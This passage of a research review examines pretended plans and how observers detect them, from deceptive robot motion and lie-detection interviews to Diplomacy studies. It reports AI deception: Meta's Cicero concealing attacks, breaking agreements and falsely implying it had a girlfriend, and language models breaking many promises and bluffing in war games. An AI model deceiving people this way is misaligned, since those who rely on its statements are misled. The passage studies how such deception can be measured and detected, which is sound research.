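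The planner's route caused wrong guesses ten times as often as the shortest route, and twice as often as a route made with Dragan and colleagues' method. Simply visiting the decoy first also worked well. Both of these successful routes misled people until about halfway, whereas the route from Dragan and colleagues' method gave away the goal after the first quarter. That method improves a starting path by small changes, so it can miss a better path on the other side of an obstacle. Since the two planners model the observer in much the same way, the weaker result probably reflects the search for a route more than a mistake about people. (The degrees of freedom printed for this experiment fit three routes and 240 people, although the design had four routes and 320, so its exact test statistics are doubtful.)

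In the second experiment, 240 participants guessed which of four possible goals was most likely and which was second most likely. The rule of visiting a decoy first failed here because it selected the decoy nearest the real goal, and that decoy was already on the shortest route. Savas and colleagues' route was significantly more deceptive. It did no better than the route from Dragan and colleagues' method on people's first guesses, but it was clearly better at keeping the real goal out of both guesses.

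The second guess makes the test more informative. A viewer whose second choice is the real goal needs little evidence to change her mind, but an experiment that records only her first choice would count her as thoroughly fooled. Allowing a second, different guess also lowers the chance that a random guesser misses the real goal, from 75% to 50% when there are four goals.

These results suggest that a route that fools the program usually fools people too, at least when they see it once, choose from a short list of goals and aren't warned. The results don't show that people reason the way the program does.

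Some evidence supports this. Viewers who misread the robot arm often said that its movement would have been inefficient if it were reaching for the other bottle. Cost-based recognition uses the same reasoning. *Human Goal Recognition as Bayesian Inference* (2024) compared several formal models and found that Bayesian inference described people's judgements well, especially when the model included a planner that works out its actions as it goes. The actions people observed influenced their judgements most.

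Timing came second, however. The formulas behind the deceptive routes ignore timing and the path the agent took to its present position, but people notice both. In Dragan and colleagues' comparison of strategies, some viewers relied on the disc's last movement and others on which side it had spent more time on. In the animator's path, the disc first moved sideways until it was in line with the wrong target. A formula based on position would favour that target at that point, but viewers tended to choose the right one because the disc seemed to be veering back.

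Moira might be able to use this by slowing down off Seal Island, as she would to haul pots. Duncan could take that as further evidence that she fished there. The success of the hovering path is consistent with this idea, but the disc on that path may have fooled people simply by staying near the wrong target for longer.

### Observers who expect a trick

Dragan and colleagues also asked six people to reach deceptively for objects on a table. Three exaggerated their movement towards the wrong object, but one moved towards it normally and said that an opponent in a game would find exaggeration suspicious. The tests with clips couldn't show whether he was right, because nobody had told the viewers to look for deception.

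Masters, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *Generation of Suspicious Behaviour*, did warn their observers. Thirty people each watched 15 animated clips, giving 430 usable trials. In a hospital, robots headed either for charging points or for scanners they mustn't touch. In a warehouse, robots pushed boxes into storage areas or out through a door to steal them. In the third setting, trucks and planes delivered three kinds of chemicals that could make an explosive if they all arrived at the same place. The instructions said that the robots, drivers and pilots knew they might be watched, and asked participants to flag suspicious activity.

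During a clip, participants could press "Suspicious", which then allowed them to press "Stop". They could also press "Safe" to end the clip. In two kinds of clip, the agent went directly to a safe or a dangerous goal. In the other three, it approached a dangerous goal in one of these ways:

- **Shoe-tying:** It went halfway to the goal, headed straight for a randomly chosen place, and repeated this until it was close. The name comes from the film detective who stops to tie his shoelace while following a suspect.
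- **Obfuscation:** It kept the dangerous goal and a safe one about equally probable for as long as it could.
- **Loitering:** It went directly to the area around the goal and moved about there at random before finishing.

| Behaviour | Participants pressed "Suspicious" | Participants pressed "Safe" | Average steps before "Suspicious" | Average distance from danger at that moment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
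| Direct to a safe goal | 23% | 52.9% | 13.6 | 13.8 |
| Direct to a dangerous goal | 91.7% | 6% | 16.2 | 14.7 |
| Shoe-tying | 88.4% | 11.6% | 30.2 | 11.6 |
| Obfuscation | 84.7% | 9.4% | 23.9 | 11.3 |
| Loitering | 87.4% | 9.2% | 22.3 | 14.6 |

Participants flagged agents that went directly to a dangerous goal slightly more often than any of the others. The three indirect behaviours were therefore significantly more suspicious only than the safe baseline, although the paper's abstract says this of the baselines in general.

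Shoe-tying and obfuscation let agents get about three steps closer to danger before participants flagged them, although the distances varied widely. This delay is harder to interpret because detours make a plan longer, but Masters and colleagues report that the differences remained after they adjusted for plan length. A later passage gives a p-value of 0.687 for the adjusted comparison, which would mean no detectable difference, but this value is inconsistent with the test statistic printed beside it.

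Participants never said which goal they thought an agent had, so a slow response could mean that they believed in a false goal or that they were still undecided. They pressed "Safe", the clearest sign that an agent had fooled them, in about one in nine shoe-tying clips, compared with one in seventeen when the agent went directly to danger. Loitering kept participants unsure the longest, with an average of 8.2 steps between pressing "Suspicious" and "Stop", compared with 4.4 for shoe-tying and about 2.5 for obfuscation.

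The design, as well as the warning, probably contributed to the high rates of suspicion. Real guards watch mostly innocent people, but four of the five behaviours in the study led towards danger, so a participant who pressed "Suspicious" every time would have been right in 80% of the clips.

People also had trouble with the chemical deliveries, which involved many more kinds of action than moving across a grid. They were much more likely to flag a harmless delivery than harmless behaviour in the other two settings. A recognition program can compare the costs of long delivery plans without difficulty, so although it agrees with people about moving dots, it may not agree with them about deliveries.

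### What the observer has to keep apart

A participant can press "Suspicious" without being able to say what the agent is pretending to do. Newman asked for fuller explanations in his study of the Ernie and Bert sketches, which he reported again in 1986. He interviewed 48 people, 12 each from first grade, third and fourth grade combined, sixth grade, and college. They saw each sketch twice. During the second showing, the interviewer stopped the tape at four points to ask about Ernie's plan and Bert's thoughts.

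About half of them, mostly first graders, thought Ernie was sincere in the cookie sketch. Like Bert, they believed the pretended plan. Six people thought Ernie had kept the larger piece, but even they supposed he would consider himself fair. They noticed that he gained from the demonstration but did not conclude that it was a pretext.

In another sketch, Ernie asks Bert to pretend to be angry, saying he wants to know what anger looks like. He suggests that Bert imagine Ernie has lost his favourite toy down the sewer. When Bert is too tired to get angry again, Ernie admits that he really did lose it. Nine of the younger children believed that Ernie just wanted to learn about anger, and five of those nine thought his confession was a lie to make Bert look angry again. These children could suspect Ernie of lying, but they suspected the wrong statement because they had accepted his pretended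 plan. The viewers who explained away the robot arm's turn made a similar mistake.

To see the trick, a viewer has to separate Ernie's intention from what Bert takes to be their mutual belief. Newman didn't think counting levels of nested belief was enough to explain how this ability develops. His evidence came from a guessing game that Flavell and colleagues published in 1968, in which one player hides either five or ten cents and an opponent guesses which. A child using a simple strategy expects the opponent to go for the larger amount, so she hides the smaller one. Another child expects the opponent to anticipate this. A third starts from the opponent's choice in a practice round and assumes that she and the opponent both expect the next choice to be the opposite. By Newman's count, her reasoning has only one more level than the second child's, but it also depends on a more complicated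 idea of what both players know.

This matters for experimental design because instructions and practice rounds affect what participants take to be shared knowledge. Players in the bottle game had just seen the robot reach directly for each bottle, while participants watching the hospital knew its robots might be hiding something. A difference between the two results could come from this preparation as much as from the deceptive movements.

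Later research on nested belief has often studied children as deceivers. In *Lying in the Elementary School Years*, Talwar, Gordon and Lee (2007) left 172 children aged 6 to 11 alone after asking them not to peek at the answer to a trivia question. Half of them peeked. Among those who lied about it, children who better understood nested beliefs were better at keeping their later answers consistent with the lie. Talwar and Lee found a similar pattern in children aged 3 to 8 who had been told not to peek at a toy. Their first denial was related to understanding what another person believes, and their ability to maintain it was related to understanding nested beliefs. These findings are correlations and concern lies about something the child had already done. A pretended plan is probably at least as demanding, since the deceiver has to keep both words and actions consistent with it.

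## Checking a stated plan against what is done

When Ruth tells Sam about the parcel, he can check her plan by questioning her before they leave the house, or by going next door and seeing what she does there. Psychologists have tried the first method on people who had planned a mock crime and used an innocent errand as a cover story. The board game Diplomacy suits the second method because players discuss their moves in messages and then submit secret orders, so researchers can compare the messages with the orders.

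### Asking how someone made the plan

For half a century, research on lie detection dealt with lies about the past. The first study of lies about intentions appeared only in 2011, according to *Do True and False Intentions Differ in Level of Abstraction?* That article calls a pretended plan a "false intention" and a sincerely stated one a "true intention".

The experiment in *Been there before?* is typical. The truth-tellers planned to look for a book in a library. The liars had a criminal plan and used the book search as their cover story. Straight after planning, participants went to a room expecting to collect tram tickets, but the experimenter instead asked them to imagine that security staff at the library entrance had picked them out for questioning. Both groups had to talk about the book search as convincingly as they could. The interviewer, who didn't know who was lying, asked what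 they intended to do, how they had planned it, and whether they had pictured it while planning.

Nobody had gone to the library yet, so the interviewer had no actions to check. But someone who had really planned the errand could remember planning it. Sooniste, Granhag and their co-workers summarised this idea in the subtitle of *True and false intentions* (2013), "asking about the past to detect lies about the future".

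The method exploits the way liars prepare, which is to guess what an interviewer will ask and think up answers, as *The Effect of Question Expectedness and Experience on Lying about Intentions* (2012) explains. This often works, because prepared lies are harder to detect than spontaneous ones, but liars can't be sure which questions will come. Ruth probably has an answer ready if Sam asks what is in the parcel. She may not have one if he asks when she decided to fetch it tonight, or whether she thought of taking the car. An honest person can answer from memory, while a liar has to invent something on the spot, and earlier studies found that liars under mental strain give fewer details.

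Liars also have reasons to say little, whatever they are asked. *Verbal Lie Detection*, a review of the field, notes that they like to keep their stories simple. Each extra detail could give an investigator a lead, and they may have to repeat the story later.

The argument has a gap, because a liar has usually planned part of her stated errand for real. Someone who means to commit a crime in a library still has to get there, so the journey is common to both plans and she can describe from memory how she chose the tram. Questions about planning should work best on the steps she doesn't intend to take, such as finding the book, but an interviewer who doesn't know the real plan can only guess which steps those are.

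A careful liar can also plan the steps she won't take. In *Unanticipated questions can yield unanticipated outcomes in investigative interviews*, liars had to claim they had carried out a task that involved finding a room on a campus. They received the same instructions and map as the people who did the task, and five minutes to prepare. The interviewers took some of their questions from Sooniste and colleagues' set about planning. These lies were about the past, but someone with a cover story about tomorrow could study a map just as well.

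Bogaard, van der Mark and Meijer (2019), in *Detecting false intentions using unanticipated questions*, tested the method on a more modern crime. Liars planned to install a virus on a network computer, and truth-tellers planned to install a presentation program. An accomplice of the researchers stopped them on the way and asked expected and unexpected questions about their intentions and planning. The researchers predicted that liars' answers would be less plausible and less detailed, but neither human coders nor a computer analysis found evidence of either difference. Unexpected questions did produce longer answers, but this does not help an interviewer if honest and dishonest answers are equally detailed.

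One negative result doesn't show that the method never works. *Do True and False Intentions Differ in Level of Abstraction?* reports that earlier studies had found some verbal differences, and that interviewing techniques could increase them. But Bogaard and colleagues describe the field's findings as mixed, which makes it hard to justify judging an individual by her answers.

Making the interview harder can even harm honest people. Fenn, McGuire and colleagues (2015), in *A reverse order interview does not aid deception detection regarding intentions*, intercepted people who had planned a task and asked some of them to describe their intentions in reverse order, to test whether the extra mental effort would help observers pick out the liars. Instead, truth-tellers appeared to be under more strain, and observers misjudged them more often. Perhaps an honest plan is hard to recite backwards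 because none of it has happened yet.

In most of these experiments, the liars differ from the truth-tellers in two ways, because they don't intend to do the errand and they are also thinking about a crime. *The mental representation of true and false intentions* describes a study of 151 people that partly avoids this problem. Some participants formed a real intention to retrieve objects from an office, and others formed a false intention about the same task. Any difference in how the two groups thought about the task would therefore more probably come from the intention itself.

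### Lies that the liars label

In Diplomacy, seven players each control a European power and compete for 34 cities and territories called supply centres. A player wins by holding 18. All units are equally strong, so attacking a defended place usually takes support from another unit, which may belong to someone else. Every turn, the players negotiate in private and then submit orders, which are revealed simultaneously and don't have to match what the players said.

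Observers can therefore see whether a player broke her word, but not whether she meant it when she gave it. In *It Takes Two to Lie*, Peskov, Cheng and colleagues (2020) asked the players. Senders had to label each message as truthful or a lie before the chat program would deliver it, and recipients then labelled whether they believed it was truthful or a lie. Twelve games produced 17,289 messages, and the senders labelled about 5% of them as lies.

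In one game, Italy became so strong that the four other remaining players teamed up. Italy told each of them separately that it would accept a five-way draw. Although Italy had deceived players throughout the game, all four believed this, and Italy then attacked.

The labels record whether the sender considered a message truthful when sending it, which the orders can't show. If Germany promises support, labels the promise truthful and doesn't deliver, it probably changed its mind or made a mistake. If Germany labels the promise a lie, it was pretending, even if events later make the promise worth keeping.

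However, each label applies to a whole message, and players had to call a message a lie if any part of it was one. They were told that a lie meant saying something they knew to be false in order to deceive. A skilled player can mislead without doing that, so the labels probably miss some pretended plans. They also cover much that has nothing to do with plans. *Should I Trust You?* (Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sorted the 842 labelled lies and found that 286 concerned moves. A few dozen more were false excuses or professions of loyalty, and over half went into a category for everything else.

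Recipients caught only 42 of the 207 lies in the two games that Peskov and colleagues set aside for testing. The paper states that humans spot 88.3% of lies, but its other figures show that this must be the share of all messages they judged correctly. Lies were so rare that a player who trusted every message would have scored about 92%. Of the messages that players suspected, only about a quarter were lies.

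The best computer program caught 38 of the same 207 lies. It caught 28 that the players had missed, and they caught 32 that it had missed. Neither caught the other 137. The lies that both caught tended to be specific. Half of them contained the word "support", which rarely appeared in the others. When a player promises a particular unit for a particular attack, the recipient can check the promise against the board. Unlike the program, players could also ask other players whether a story was true.

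### How Cicero tied its words to its moves

In 2022, Meta entered a program called Cicero in an online Diplomacy league without telling its opponents that they were playing a machine. Cicero finished in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game. In *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022) report that they got it to play this well while being "largely honest and helpful" to the players it talked to.

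Cicero's messages start from its plans. During each negotiation, it works like this:

1. A planning program predicts what every player will do, using the board and the conversations so far, and chooses Cicero's best orders.
2. These orders become part of an "intent", a set of planned actions for Cicero and the player it is addressing. For the other player, Cicero selects the action it would like best from those that the player is reasonably likely to take.
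3. A language model writes a message to fit the intent.
4. Filters reject messages that are nonsensical, contradict the intent or would harm Cicero's position.
5. Cicero recomputes its intent every time it sends or receives a message, and at the end of the turn it plays the latest one.

The language model had to learn from human games which message goes with which plan. The orders that players eventually played did not reliably show what they had planned when they sent a message, since some had lied and others had changed their minds. The researchers therefore trained a second model on games in which players seemed to have been truthful, and used it to estimate the sender's plan at the time of each message.

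The fifth step allows Cicero to break its word without having lied. Suppose Cicero, playing France, tells Germany that it will pull its fleet back from England, and this is its plan at the time. England then sends a hostile message. Cicero recomputes its plan, decides to attack, and never tells Germany. This looks like a betrayal to Germany, but Cicero never announced one plan while holding another.

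It is less clear whether Cicero had made a promise in any full sense. On Bratman's account, someone who intends to do something doesn't reconsider it without a reason, but Cicero reconsidered its plans with every message. Its calculations favoured orders that fitted its conversations, but only slightly, and it gave those conversations more weight when predicting what other players would do than when choosing its own orders.

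Cicero's statements about later turns were even less closely tied to its plans. Its planning program chose orders only for the current turn, and a model that imitated human players supplied the intended orders for later turns. If Cicero proposed a joint attack for next year, the proposal was based on what a person might do in its place, and the planning program might never have evaluated the attack.

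Cicero's messages also didn't always match its plans. Experts judged that 93% of its unfiltered messages were consistent with its plan. In a separate test, the filter for contradictions caught 65% of the messages it should have caught. Another filter blocked messages that would reveal a damaging plan to an enemy, so Cicero could keep quiet about an attack. An ally who receives friendly messages about everything else may well draw the wrong conclusion from this concealment.

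*AI Deception* (2023) disputes Meta's account. It concludes from transcripts of the games that Cicero broke agreements and engaged in "premeditated deception". It also reports that Cicero once went offline for ten minutes and, when a player asked where it had been, gave an excuse implying it was a person with a girlfriend. The excuse was false, but it wasn't about Cicero's orders, so tying messages to planned moves could not have prevented it.

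Premeditation is harder to establish. According to *AI Deception*, Cicero betrayed its allies when the alliances no longer served its aim of winning. Constant replanning would produce this pattern even without premeditation. To show premeditation, one would need to know what Cicero intended when it sent the friendly message, which the message and the later order don't show. The difference matters for fixing the program, because better filters would reduce messages that contradict the current plan, but preventing broken promises would require Cicero to keep its plans or announce when it drops them.

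### Three records of one decision

Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, also collected the players' earlier plans. They ran 24 games, each between Cicero and two to four people. Before each round of negotiation, the human players entered the orders they had in mind, and the researchers took Cicero's from its internal record. A program then translated the messages into moves so the researchers could compare them with the final orders.

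They used the early orders to measure persuasion, counting a player as persuaded when she made a move that somebody had suggested and that wasn't in her original orders. The same three records can also help distinguish a pretended plan from a change of mind. In the table, Germany tells England that it will move a fleet to Sweden.

| Germany's orders before the talks | Final orders | Most likely explanation |
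|---|---|---|
| Attack Norway | Attack Norway | Germany pretended to have a plan for Sweden. |
| Move to Sweden | Attack Norway | Germany meant it and changed its mind. |
| Move to the North Sea | Move to Sweden | England persuaded Germany. |
| Move to the North Sea | Move to Denmark | Unclear. Germany may have agreed sincerely and then changed its mind again. |

Even the first row isn't conclusive, because Germany might have agreed in good faith and then gone back to its first idea. The human players' early orders date from before the talks, so they don't show what a player planned when sending a message. The sender's own label fills this gap for people, and a complete log of Cicero's intents would fill it for Cicero.

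Wongkamjan and colleagues measure deception using only a player's message and final order. They count a broken commitment when a player commits to a move and doesn't make it. They recognise that the player may have made an honest mistake or changed plans without saying so, but they still treat an unannounced change of plan as deception because it leaves the other player with a false belief. By the definition used here, such a change involves a pretended plan only if the player wants the false belief to remain.

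By this measure, people broke commitments to one another in 1.5% of messages and to Cicero in 1.2%. Cicero broke them in 0.76% of its messages to people and about 0.6% of those to other copies of itself. But when the researchers checked a sample, only 51% of the commitments the automatic detector had flagged as broken were actually broken, and it had missed 29% of the broken ones. Differences this small could partly reflect how easily the detector could parse each side's English.

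The human players suspected Cicero of lying in 14.4% of its messages, but suspected other people in only 7.1% of theirs. They knew that one player was a program and could usually identify it by the end of a game, so they may have suspected it more for that reason. They may also have mistaken its errors for lies. Their suspicions of other people were no more accurate. Players labelled 45 of their messages to other humans as lies, and the recipients caught five.

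### Offers that are too good

Comparing messages with orders comes too late for the target, who must decide what to do before the orders appear. *Should I Trust You?* describes a program that examines an offer beforehand, using the part of Cicero that estimates how well each player will do after any combination of moves.

Suppose Austria asks Italy to send an army to help in Serbia, and promises something in return. The program calculates three quantities:

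- **Bait** is how much Italy gains by agreeing instead of following its own plan, if Austria keeps its word.
- **Switch** is how much worse off Italy is if it agrees and Austria betrays it than if Austria keeps its word.
- **Edge** is how much Austria gains from Italy's agreement, if Austria intends the betrayal all along.

With some invented values, the calculation looks like this:

| Italy | Austria | Value to Italy | Value to Austria |
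|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees | Keeps its word | 6 | not needed |
| Follows its own plan | Keeps its word | 4 | not needed |
| Agrees | Betrays Italy | 1 | 7 |
| Follows its own plan | Betrays Italy | not needed | 3 |

The bait is 6 − 4 = 2, so Italy has a reason to agree. The switch is 6 − 1 = 5, so Italy also has a lot to lose. The edge is 7 − 3 = 4, which gives Austria a strong motive to deceive. A classifier uses these numbers and the wording of the message to decide whether the offer is deceptive.

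This comes closer to the fox's strategy than a comparison of moves does. The fox's invitation has plenty of bait, since breakfast is attractive if the fox means it, and the edge is the meal the fox gets if the rooster comes down. But the three numbers describe Austria's opportunity, and an honest ally may have the same opportunity and not take it, since close allies are often in a position to hurt each other.

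In a test set of 1,000 messages, 80 of them lies, 95% of the messages the classifier flagged were lies. This precision is impressive compared with that of an ordinary language model, which flagged nearly half of all messages when Wongkamjan and colleagues asked it directly. But precision doesn't measure how many lies a detector misses. A detector that flagged only 20 messages, 19 of them lies, would have the same precision and miss 61 of the 80 lies.

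The researchers also tried comparing the orders a player announced with those Cicero would choose in her position if nobody could talk. They flagged a message if at least half the orders differed. This method assumes that honest players plan as Cicero does. It would flag a sincere message from a beginner with a bad plan. It would also flag an honest proposal that makes sense only if an ally cooperates, and securing that cooperation is usually why players negotiate.

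### Language models that make promises

Cicero needed special training on human games. More recent experiments use general-purpose language models, which receive a description of the board and write both messages and orders. Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, tracked the promises of four such models over eight games each. One language model picked out the promises, and another checked whether the orders that followed kept them. The average share of promises broken ranged from 35% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 51% for Kimi K2.

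These figures aren't comparable to the 1.5% for people, which is a share of all messages, including the majority that contain no promise. The automatic judges were also imperfect. In a check on 50 messages, they agreed 84% of the time, which is only moderate agreement after correcting for chance.

The rates depended heavily on the kind of promise:

| Promise | Share broken, lowest to highest of the four models |
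|---|---|
| Neutrality (not interfering) | 10–30% |
| Defence (such as a non-aggression pact) | 19–49% |
| Offence (a coordinated attack) | 60–78% |
| Support for another player's unit | 66–76% |

Duffy and colleagues suggest that the models understand which promises would limit them most and break those, but incompetence could produce much the same pattern. A model can keep a promise of neutrality by doing nothing, and Mistral Small, one of the four models, ordered its units to stay put 59% of the time with the basic instructions. Supporting an ally requires an order in the correct notation that matches the ally's own move, and the paper reports that models seldom used support orders and often got them wrong.

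The game software rejected between 6% and 14% of orders. If a retry also failed, the software made the unit hold its position, so a promised attack could fail to happen without the model deciding to break its promise. Rejections at this rate can't explain why models broke most of their promises to attack, unless promised attacks were rejected much more often than other orders. But a model can also break a promise by mistake with a valid order. A fairer test of pretence would leave out promises followed by an invalid order and check whether the model gained anything by breaking the others.

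Among Us secretly assigns some players the role of impostor, so researchers know from the start who has something to hide. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses these roles to compare what language models say in meetings with how they move. A player's role shows their general aim but not whether a particular statement is part of a pretended plan, since an impostor can also tell the truth. Peskov and colleagues preferred Diplomacy partly because any player may lie to or be honest with anyone.

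*Age of LLM* (2026) compares each message with the sender's actions in the same turn of a two-player war game. The models launched 46 nuclear attacks. They sent a message with every attack and announced 48% of them outright. When a model built up its weapons without mentioning it, the paper calls this a possible "false calm", but allows that the model may have forgotten to write, because messages were optional. About 28% of the last messages from losing players contained threats or boasts, which the paper counts as bluffs. Since neither player could see the whole map, some losers may have believed their own threats.

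### What private notes can add

In Duffy and colleagues' experiments, language models playing Diplomacy keep private strategic diaries. If a model wrote "I will take Norway while England thinks I am going to Sweden", told England that it was going to Sweden, and then took Norway, the case for a pretended plan would be much stronger than with the message and order alone. A diary entry that still favoured Sweden would suggest that the model changed its mind later. An entry that favoured Norway, together with an invalid order to move there, would suggest a failed betrayal. The promise-tracking study didn't compare diary entries with messages and orders, so its figures can't distinguish these cases.

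Private notes are useful evidence only if they reflect what determines the orders. Cicero's final intent does, because the program plays the orders it contains. A model that keeps a diary later reads it along with everything else about the game, but might choose its orders for reasons that never appear in the diary. Duffy and colleagues noticed that orders from previous rounds tended to sway models. Removing the list of past orders from what one model read made its new orders more successful. A model might therefore write a sensible plan and then repeat its orders from the previous turn.

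In the same experiments, Duffy and colleagues often replayed a single phase of a game between 30 and 120 times, changing one thing in the instructions. A researcher could test the diary this way by keeping the board and the messages the same, replacing the entry about Norway with one about Sweden, and seeing how often the orders changed. If the model attacked Norway equally often with either entry, the diary would be poor evidence of its plan, even if the model wrote frankly in it about betrayal.
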